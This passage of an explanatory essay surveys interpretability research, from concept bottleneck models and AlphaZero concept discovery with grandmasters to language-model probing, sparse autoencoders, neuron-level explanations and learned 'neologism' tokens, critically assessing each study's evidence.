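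A recent system for knees has the same difficulty. Irfan, Khatim and colleagues (2026), in *Knee-xRAI*, trained networks to measure narrowing, spurs and sclerosis, then built two graders. One used only the measurements and graded 54 percent of knees correctly on the full five-grade scale. The other, which they chose for deployment, also received the image and graded 66 percent correctly. When they deleted the narrowing measurements from the second grader, the share of the most severe cases it recognised fell from 88 percent to zero, so narrowing did contribute to its grades. Deleting the spur or sclerosis measurements made almost no difference.

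Irfan and colleagues interpret this ranking as matching how doctors grade knees, which is doubtful because spurs are one of the three signs in the scale. More likely, spurs ranked low because their measurements were poor (at one of the four sites they barely agreed with the specialists' scores) and the grader got better evidence from the image. In either case, a radiologist's correction to a spur measurement would probably leave the grade unchanged.

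### Concepts that nobody listed

Designers can also let a network form its own concepts, rather than giving it a list, and then test whether people understand them. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a component that re-expresses a network's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The score for each answer is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activity is a sum over pixels. In one picture, for example, the concept "yellow" supplies 4.3 percent of the score for "school bus". People in a user study rated *FaCT*'s concepts more interpretable than those from earlier methods. Yet existing human annotations of the pictures often had no label for these concepts, or none at the right level of detail, even for easily recognised ones such as a ship's mast or the blaze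 on a dog's face.

*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) combines the two approaches. People label only broad concepts, and the method finds levels of narrower ones beneath them, such as "red apple" under "apple". A user can correct the model at any level. In artificial kitchen scenes, the discovered concepts matched human ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.8. But the researchers scored only the discoveries that matched a prepared list of human concepts, so the figures don't cover the rest. Correcting some of the discovered concepts left accuracy unchanged or reduced it.

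A missing concept can also make the known ones seem to contradict each other. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance from the North and South Poles. She expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. Then a traveller dives into the ocean and gets closer to both. She can reconcile the two concepts only once she has a third, depth.

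To detect this, they compare a concept model with features that a sparse autoencoder has found in the same data. Let s(a, b) be the similarity between two concepts, positive if they push the verdict the same way and negative if they oppose each other. Known concepts 1 and 2 are *frustrated* by a hidden feature *h* if

sign s(1, 2) ≠ sign [ s(1, *h*) × s(2, *h*) ]

Their real example is sarcasm in news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, so the left side is negative. Emotional intensity accompanies both, so the right side is positive.

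In 600 simulated datasets, a frustrating hidden concept made bottleneck models less accurate and worse at estimating the concepts they did have, though the task was no harder for an ordinary network. For the headlines and for telling gulls from terns, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two. The evidence for this is weak (p = 0.049). The researchers also chose the missing concept themselves, so the method has not yet found a previously unknown one.

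The idea still complicates the matching claim, because when a machine's features conflict with the experts' concepts, the experts may be missing something, as Guid's chess expert was before he thought of "king area". A network trained to reproduce the experts' list would then have the same omission.

### Shared labels and shared meaning

In all the versions with a fixed list of concepts, people supplied the concepts and the labels, and the models learned from them how to recognise a spur and how to combine spurs into a grade. Nobody wrote rules for either step, so the rules claim fails here, as it did for the soybeans. The matching claim holds up better, since the models could take a doctor's correction only because they had learned to compute a number for each of her concepts.

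Training only teaches the network to match labels, and these are expensive to produce. Even in the large study behind the knee data, radiologists scored the full list of findings only for participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else. A single radiologist scored most of the findings, so the "doctors' concept" of a spur was often one doctor's reading. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists ten designs and six problems, including leakage and weak grounding in the image, and no design addresses all six.

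Whether the concepts help people depends on the task. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) had 363 people sort emails into genuine and fraudulent, with help from a model that was right 80 percent of the time. People were right 76 percent of the time unaided, 81 percent with the model's verdict, and 83 percent when they also saw its six concepts, which was not a significant improvement over the verdict alone. The concepts helped more when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw them were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the verdict. Letting people change the concepts gave no further improvement overall.

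After a second experiment, with 342 people and two species of sparrow, Bogani and colleagues concluded that concept models work better than a prediction alone only when the task seems hard, the concepts are easy to spot and people actively change them. Participants chose whether to change any concepts, so those who did may have been more careful. Experts may also behave differently from the public. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts made about half their changes to correct errors and the rest to adjust features, and they reported giving the model's predictions little weight.

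## AlphaZero: teaching grandmasters what a network taught itself

The networks that graded knee X-rays used doctors' concepts because people had supplied the labels. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess without such labels. It started with the rules and no human games, and came to play better than any person. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether a machine develops experts' concepts when nobody supplies them, and whether experts can learn new concepts from the machine.

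### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a position and produces a probability *p* for each possible move and a number *v* for the expected result of the game. The search looks ahead from the current position by trying moves that the network rates highly and running the network again on the positions they lead to. It then concentrates on the moves that turn out well.

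Training is a loop:

1. The program plays against itself, at first with random weights in the network. The search runs 800 explorations before each move.
2. For each position, the program records how the search divided its effort among the moves, as probabilities π, and who eventually won.
3. A training program adjusts the weights to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to the result. For the moves, the error it reduces is −Σ π(*m*) log *p*(*m*), summed over every move *m*.
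4. The improved network takes over in the search, and the next games are slightly better.

The search plays better than the network would alone, so the network always has a stronger player to imitate.

### Reading human concepts from the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside this network. Their group included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. After each of its 20 main layers, the network holds the position as 16,384 numbers. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of such numbers that tries to reproduce a concept:

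estimate = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ + *b*

For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether the player is in check, a further step turns the sum into a probability. The researchers fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games, using a penalty that kept most weights at zero, and tested the probe on new positions. They left AlphaZero unchanged. If a probe works, its weights form a concept vector.

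Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with a hand-written method of evaluating positions. In a longer preprint of the study, also called *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that a probe of the tenth layer reproduced Stockfish's overall score with an *r*² above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always giving the average. The same probe did very badly early in training, so AlphaZero had acquired the information through play.

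The researchers also predicted *v* from the difference in the number of pieces on each side, and the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. The network learned the value of the pieces first, and king safety and mobility later. Kramnik described much the same order when he compared games from four stages of training, before he had seen the other results.

AlphaZero therefore learned some of the concepts that human experts use, though its designers had not specified them. Michie and Johnston thought designers would have to restructure machines to fit people, but here some of the similarity seems to come from the game itself, since any strong player has to learn that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

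A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to read, but not that the network uses it or that the network has that concept rather than a correlated one. In the zoo example, unit C responds to animals that are tawny and have claws. A probe could correctly read "carnivore" from unit C for cheetahs, tigers, zebras and giraffes, because only the first two have claws, but it would fail on a grey wolf, which has claws but isn't tawny. McGrath and colleagues therefore describe their findings as correlations.

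A failed probe is ambiguous too. Stockfish's measure of threats was much easier to read in AlphaZero's early layers than in later ones. The preprint suggests that the later layers may use the information and then discard it, or may store it in a form that no weighted sum can recover. When the researchers looked for patterns in the later layers without using human concepts, they could not explain most of what they found.

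### What only the machine knows

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the others, and they had described the work earlier in a preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They picture what people know (H) and what the machine knows (M) as two overlapping circles:

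- **M ∩ H** is what both know, such as the value of a queen.
- **H − M** is what only people know. A player may know how to unsettle an opponent who is short of time, for example, while AlphaZero learned only to play the best move.
- **M − H** is what only the machine knows. Their example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators.

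The matching claim would have designers keep a machine's knowledge inside H. Schut and colleagues tried to enlarge H instead.

### A concept as the difference between two plans

When AlphaZero considers a position, its search tree contains a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. If the preferred line pursues some idea that a rejected one does not, a vector for that idea should score the positions in the preferred line higher. Let **z**ₜ⁺ be the numbers in one layer after *t* moves of the preferred line, and **z**ₜ⁻ the numbers after *t* moves of the rejected one. The method looks for the vector **v** that solves

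minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|

subject to **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ for every *t* up to *T*

The researchers try to keep irrelevant information out of a concept by minimising this sum, which leaves most entries of **v** at zero. If the plan is to prevent something, they reverse the inequality. The problem is *convex*, so a computer cannot get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

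Suppose a layer held only three numbers. After one move they are (2, 1, 3) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 1) in the rejected one, and after two moves they are (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 1). The differences are (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 1, 2). The vector (0, 0, 0.5) scores the preferred line higher by 1 both times, and its entries add up to 0.5. The vector (1, 2, 0) does equally well, but its entries add up to 3, so the method chooses the former. The third number alone is enough to tell the lines apart. (This example requires a margin of 1. Without some margin, a vector of zeros would satisfy every inequality at no cost.)

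To choose which layers to search, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted the independent directions in which its activations varied for each set. In layer 19, they counted 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. In layer 23, which leads to the choice of move, they counted 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for the grandmasters'. They take the surplus as evidence that M − H is not empty, but this evidence is indirect because an extra direction may not represent a useful idea.

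### Filters for novelty and teachability

Most of the vectors that this search produces are of no interest. Some stand for things players already know, and others apply to a single position. The novelty filter compares how well each vector can be built from the main directions in the two sets of games:

novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games)

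The error is the squared distance between **v** and the closest combination of the given directions. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive however many directions they used. This test measures what appears in grandmasters' games, not everything they know, so an idea that they understand but avoid playing could pass as new.

The teachability filter uses a second network as a student:

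1. Find *prototypes* of the concept, which are positions where **v** also scores AlphaZero's preferred line above a rejected one.
2. Take as the student the latest version of AlphaZero, from earlier in its training, that chooses the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 percent of these positions.
3. Train the student on some of the prototypes to match the finished version's move probabilities.
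4. Test it on prototypes it has not seen.

Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes seem to have been better training in general, as well as for the one concept. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving about 17 of every thousand vectors.

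Passing this test shows that a concept can be taught to a network that already represents chess much as AlphaZero does, because the student is an earlier version of AlphaZero. A separate test was needed to find out whether a person could learn the concept.

### Queen to c1

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king on f8. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook (Rxh5) and try to break through. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the first rank (Qc1) and then regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on Black's king, which gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

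The **z**⁺ values come from the line that starts with Qc1, and the **z**⁻ values come from a rejected line, such as one starting with Rxh5. The concept is whatever makes **v** score the Qc1 line higher at each step. Other prototypes are positions where the same **v** separates a good plan from a worse one. Schut and colleagues describe this concept roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, but warn that any label like this oversimplifies it.

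Players already know how to retreat a queen or switch to the other side of the board, but doing so when an attack looks ready is unusual. Much of M − H may consist of familiar ideas like these, combined in situations where they go against human principles.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach such concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

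1. The grandmaster chose a move in each position and explained the choice.
2. The grandmaster saw the same positions again, now with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play.
3. The grandmaster chose moves in new positions for the same concepts.

Nobody told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts to them. They learned only from positions and moves, as Roycroft had from his endgame table, but the method had selected the positions they saw. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

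| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers to 24. (The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16 better than 7 out of 15.)

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which is hard to reconcile with such mixed results. If scores changed by whole puzzles, for a net gain of 11, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is still unlikely to be chance, but it is much weaker evidence than a standard error of 0.12 would imply.

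The grandmasters admired the ideas and found them difficult. They called some moves "clever" and "something new", and one called a position "very complicated". In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop directly to e3, as most players would. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after this sacrifice if Black's pawn is on h6, because Black's king is vulnerable, but is lost if the pawn is not there.

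### A concept or a habit?

The grandmaster in this example solved none of the four puzzles for the concept at first, and two of four new ones after studying it. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and the sacrifice of a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the two positions have in common, which makes it hard to know what the grandmaster learned.

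He may have learned something more general, such as to distrust the natural move. Anyone who sees a dozen puzzles in which the obvious attack is wrong has reason to look for something odd in the next dozen. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely in elite players, who always look for hidden ideas. Luck may also have mattered, because the puzzles were divided between the phases at random, and with only four in each phase, one set could easily have been harder than the other.

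The study would have been stronger with a control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions that had no concept in common, and then took the same test. It made this comparison only for the student networks. It also does not show ultra-strong machine learning, since the grandmasters saw only examples and no explanations.

A better test could also include positions where the unusual plan is wrong. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, use such positions to check whether a proposed explanation of a move captures anything general. They have language models write *motifs*, short programs that return true or false for a position, and keep those that are true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. The motif for being ahead in material, for instance, is true in 61.5 percent of their winning positions and 5.5 percent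 of their losing ones.

To explain why one move is better than another, the method selects motifs that tend to be true after the better move and false after the worse one. Press and Golubev then test these motifs on three groups of new positions: those that follow the better move, those that follow the worse move, and those that follow the better move and a later mistake that loses the advantage. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the first two groups in some game, but it will usually still be true after the later mistake.

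With this method, the best language model averaged 29.6 percent, compared with 3.1 percent when it had to explain the moves directly. Both figures are below the roughly 35 percent that random answers would average. Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred the motifs 59.9 percent of the time, but the margin of error includes an even split. Press and Golubev do not claim that the motifs describe how the chess program reasons. A grandmaster who had only learned to distrust natural moves would do badly on their third kind of position, where the unusual plan has already gone wrong.

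### Do the deeper layers become alien?

Teaching people what the most powerful networks have learned may get harder if those networks drift away from human concepts as they compute. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found signs of this drift in a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without any search. They tested whether its internal numbers distinguished positions with a given concept from positions without it, using methods that included a version of Schut's sparse vectors. The six concepts included control of the centre and *knight outposts*, which are secure advanced squares for a knight.

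The sparse vectors detected concepts with up to about 85 percent accuracy in the early layers, but typically with only 50 to 65 percent by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking, and call those in the later layers "alien".

They also tried 240 positions from Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places so that players cannot rely on memorised openings. Vectors fitted on ordinary chess recognised knight outposts 83.6 percent of the time in ordinary games and 72.4 percent in Chess960. The paper reports an overall drop of 10 to 20 percent, but its table shows drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points. This is evidence that the network's version of a concept depends partly on familiar positions. A chess master's might too, since De Groot's masters lost their remarkable memory for positions when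 the pieces were shuffled.

A less dramatic explanation for the decline in deeper layers is that the network needs information about outposts while evaluating the position but may not need to keep it while choosing a move. McGrath and colleagues gave this as one explanation for the fading of threats in AlphaZero. Another human concept, whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, instead became easier to read all the way through the network.

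Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found understandable features in deep layers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They broke the network's internal numbers down into features that are active only occasionally, guessed what each one stood for, and checked the guess against a rule. One feature in layer 14 marks the square to which the network is about to move a piece, and the rule held 99.2 percent of the time when the feature was active. Another, in layer 13, marks squares from which a queen or rook could give checkmate, though its rule held only 64.5 percent of the time. Because these are a selection of features that the researchers could interpret, they don't show how much of the deep layers people could understand. But a layer that has lost some strategic concepts can evidently still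 contain features that people understand.

Lin and colleagues also went beyond probing by changing features and observing the effect on the network's choice of move. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. Without search, the network gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent, below the 35.8 percent it gave a pawn capture. The researchers traced the checkmate's lower probability to features that gave too much weight to the defensive role of a pawn on g2.

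### How far people's concepts can change

Michie and Johnston argued for redesigning machines on the premise that people's mental structures cannot be changed. The four grandmasters are some evidence against that premise, though weaker than the headline result suggests. The history of both games provides broader evidence. McGrath and colleagues used entropy, which ID3 also uses, to measure the variety of first moves in recorded chess games. Twenty equally likely first moves would give log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits. Games from before 1800 gave only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn two squares. Top-level games at the end of the twentieth century gave 1.87 bits, as players had learned to see good positions where their predecessors had not.

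Machines can speed up this kind of change. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players improved after AlphaGo by breaking away from traditional strategies. This study had no control group either, but it included many more players than the four grandmasters, and they had years to learn.

*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) found that the lines chess programs recommend often exceed the cognitive limits of most players, especially non-experts. Given those limits, a new concept is useful to a player only if it reduces how much they have to work out. The grandmasters' study did not measure whether AlphaZero's concepts do that for weaker players.

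The study also does not address Michie's main worry. It always treated AlphaZero's move as the right answer, so the grandmasters were learning to agree with the machine. A supervisor also has to recognise when a machine is wrong, and concepts people already have may be more useful for this than new ones. For example, anyone who knows what checkmate is could have overruled Leela's network when it preferred the pawn capture.

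## Language models: reading, naming and asking about learned concepts

AlphaZero arrived at some of the experts' chess concepts without seeing any human games. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead learns mostly from text written by people. A training program adjusts the network's weights until it is good at predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) across a huge amount of text. Nobody gives the network rules or a list of concepts, but the text is full of the concepts people use and the reasons they give one another.

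A language model can also answer questions about its own answers. If one had played the rook's side at Toronto, it would have given Berliner and Day a fuller answer than "It's in the table." This looks like the conceptual interface Michie wanted, and nobody had to design it. But the old complaint about friendly front ends also applies here, because a sensible-sounding reply may have no connection with the computation that chose the move.

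### Whether networks use human concepts

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or changing it must change what the concept contributes to the answer. The probes of AlphaZero tested only the first condition. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

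Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes experiments that meet the second condition in Claude, the company's language model. At each token, Claude holds a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. The researchers wanted to know which words the numbers in a middle layer made Claude more likely to produce, either immediately or later. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives the method as

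J = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J*h*))

*h* is the list of numbers at the middle layer, and *h*_final is the list at the last layer. J measures how a small change in *h* affects *h*_final, averaged over a thousand texts. W is the model's own table for turning its final numbers into a score for each token, and "norm" and "softmax" only rescale the numbers.

When Claude is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears among the top words partway through the layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language, the continent and the currency.

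This is good evidence that Claude uses concepts like "spider" as steps towards an answer, much as a person would. But these patterns cover only a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the network's internal activity. After they were deleted, Claude still wrote fluently and picked facts out of passages, but its multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. The method was also bound to find concepts that people have, because it looks for one pattern per token in the vocabulary. If the rest of the activity contains concepts that have no word, the method would not find them.

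### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders to look for concepts without starting from a list of words. *FaCT* also used them to find the unlabelled concepts in its image networks. Researchers use them because single neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things. One explanation, called *superposition*, is that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, which also serve other concepts.

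Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three concepts, each as a direction:

- bridges: (1, 0)
- San Francisco: (0, 1)
- the Golden Gate Bridge: (0.6, 0.8)

Neither neuron has a concept to itself. For some sentence, the two neurons hold (3, 4). A sparse autoencoder that has learned these directions, and may use only one at a time, works like this:

1. It scores the pair against each direction by multiplying matching entries and adding up. The scores are 3, 4 and (3 × 0.6) + (4 × 0.8) = 5.
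2. It keeps the largest score and sets the others to zero.
3. It rebuilds the pair from what is left: 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

"Golden Gate Bridge, strength 5" keeps all the information in (3, 4) and is easier to read. A training program finds the directions by making the rebuilt numbers match the originals as closely as possible across many texts. A person, or more often another language model, then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this for the open model Llama 3 and then changed the model's output by turning features up or down. Anthropic once let the public talk to a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned far up. The podcast Cognitive Revolution uses this example to introduce the technique.

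But 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) also makes (3, 4), so an autoencoder with room for only two directions would describe the same sentence as "bridges, 3; San Francisco, 4" and rebuild it just as well. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, stress that small changes in the size of the dictionary, or in how many features may be active, can produce very different features with similar errors. Even random directions may do about as well on automatic scores of how interpretable the features are. The labels therefore depend partly on the network and partly on the autoencoder's settings. Rocchi and colleagues suggest checking whether a few features add up to each concept in a network trained on human labels. This uses human concepts to test the autoencoder's description, and the remaining features need not match anything people have a word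 for.

### The return of the single neuron

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the untangling had mostly been unnecessary. He had helped find the examples that persuaded researchers to give up on neurons. The most famous was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, he now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that both have.

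He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 percent of *neuron poles* have one main job. (A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole.) Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. He argues that much of what had looked like a jumble comes from neurons extending their original job to related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

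He calls the essay a working hypothesis and admits that the 90 percent figure depends on what one counts as a single job and how much weak activity one includes. In MIT Technology Review's report, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' workings.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a related Qwen model. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activity with values guessed from its description repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. These tests are close to Michie's demand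 that an explanation should prove itself in use, except that no person was tested. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons do rather than what activates them. Each neuron multiplies its activity by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, so one can check which words that list makes more likely. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it added "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer.

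No theologian or security expert would group those two subjects together, so the neuron's category is as foreign to them as the zoo's "type B" is to zoologists. But anyone can understand the category once someone explains it in a sentence. Reading neurons or autoencoder features requires this kind of explanation, but the network doesn't have to sort the world as experts do.

Older evidence against explaining networks by single neurons comes from *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, which found that in AlexNet, an early image network, combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations. A possible answer is Cammarata's finding that newer designs made the last layer of a similarly old network almost entirely legible.

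The number of neurons is a harder problem to solve. Tigges and colleagues could silence all but the strongest 7.8 percent of the neurons they studied with little harm, but that still leaves 320 per layer for each token. A person making the 18 mental discriminations a second that Michie and Johnston allowed would need about 18 seconds to glance once at each of those 320. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a test of 23 open models in which larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. So people may be able to understand individual neurons while the whole model stays far outside the human window, unless other programs do most of the reading.

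People overseeing a model may not need to understand all of it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to flag harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose networks completely, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now concentrates on catching and tracing misbehaviour.

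### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that it is usually a mistake to assume that a neuron labelled "sentiment" represents what people mean by the word. Their premise is that human and machine concepts differ, even where they seem to match. They would call the network's concept *sentiment*ₘ, as a reminder that it only overlaps with the human one, and would coin words for machine concepts that have no human counterpart.

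They concede that a long description in existing language might replace a new word, but compare this to having to describe a house every time you mention one. They also reject the idea that larger models will converge on human concepts, because a machine that outperforms people will probably have more concepts that people lack.

Experiments by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, show how to add such a word:

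1. Add a token to the model's vocabulary. Like every token it needs an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it, and this starts as a copy of some unrelated word's.
2. Collect questions and, for each, an answer that displays the concept. To each question, add a request for an answer of the new kind, such as "Give me a *c* answer", where *c* is the new word.
3. Adjust the numbers in the new embedding until the model tends to give answers like the examples. Leave the rest of the model as it was.

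They tried seven simple concepts on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and measured how far each word moved the model from its ordinary behaviour towards the examples:

share of gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (score of the examples − ordinary score)

Then they asked Gemma what the new word meant. To check its answers, they replaced the word in the request with Gemma's description of it, or with a synonym it had given, and measured the effect again.

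| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

So Gemma could often describe a word whose definition it had never seen. Some of the synonyms were strange, such as "lack", which came from an earlier, informal trial with single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65 percent of the gap to single-sentence answers. With this request, its tiramisu recipe ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because both models respond to it as a request for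 brevity, although English speakers don't use it that way.

Some of the synonyms in the table may reflect each new word's starting point more than what training added. For short answers, the new word's numbers started as a copy of those for "accurate", and the synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". For frequent use of "like", the starting word was "single", and the synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "single". A high score also doesn't guarantee a correct definition. The long description for wrong answers recommended random words and strings of characters, which produced worse answers than the examples it was meant to describe.

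More importantly, people already had all seven concepts. The closest to a machine concept in the study was "an answer that a stronger model finds more probable". Gemma gave such answers 67 percent of the time with a trained word and 28 percent with only a few examples. People can use the word to control this property, but they don't learn from it what the property is.

Later experiments also used learned words to control models. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that new words steered a model better than a standard way of retraining it on the same examples. When they asked the model about a new word, it occasionally made up others. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trained words from written definitions alone. Negating its word for "hallucination" made the model invent fewer facts, and asserting it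 made the model invent more.

This approach assumes that the model's concepts differ from ours, and it relies on people being able to learn what a new word refers to. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts provide some evidence that they can, but none of these language-model experiments tested people.

### The model as teacher

If a model has concepts that people lack, it could perhaps teach people those concepts in conversation. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, call this *agentic interpretability*. Over many turns, the model tracks what the user knows and has misunderstood, and adapts its explanations and exercises accordingly. They imagine, for example, a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It would detect that a player understands sacrifices but is weak in slow positional play, and would set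 puzzles that lead from the player's current understanding to a concept called *super_chess_37*.

Kim and colleagues also explain how to test what the person has learned. A concept is a function *f* that assigns a value *c* to each input *x*, or to each input and output together. For example, *c* could be whether the model would rate an answer as good. After the conversation, the person predicts *c* for new cases, and the researchers compare the predictions with the model's actual ratings. If nobody can compute *f*, they would instead measure success at a task, such as whether the person's chess rating goes up.

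This resembles Michie's test for ultra-strong learning, but without his control group. If a model approves 80 answers in 100, someone who always predicts approval will be right 80 percent of the time without understanding anything. A fair test would compare people who talked to the model with people who saw only its verdicts. Kim and colleagues report no experiment of either kind. In the circuit-testing study, machine-written explanations gave no advantage over practice, though those were fixed texts rather than conversations.

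The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that models "do not know why they behave as they do". Researchers at Anthropic gave an example in 2025, when they traced how an earlier version of Claude added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. Its training text contains many accounts of how people add but none of how this network does, so it could easily produce a fluent but wrong explanation.

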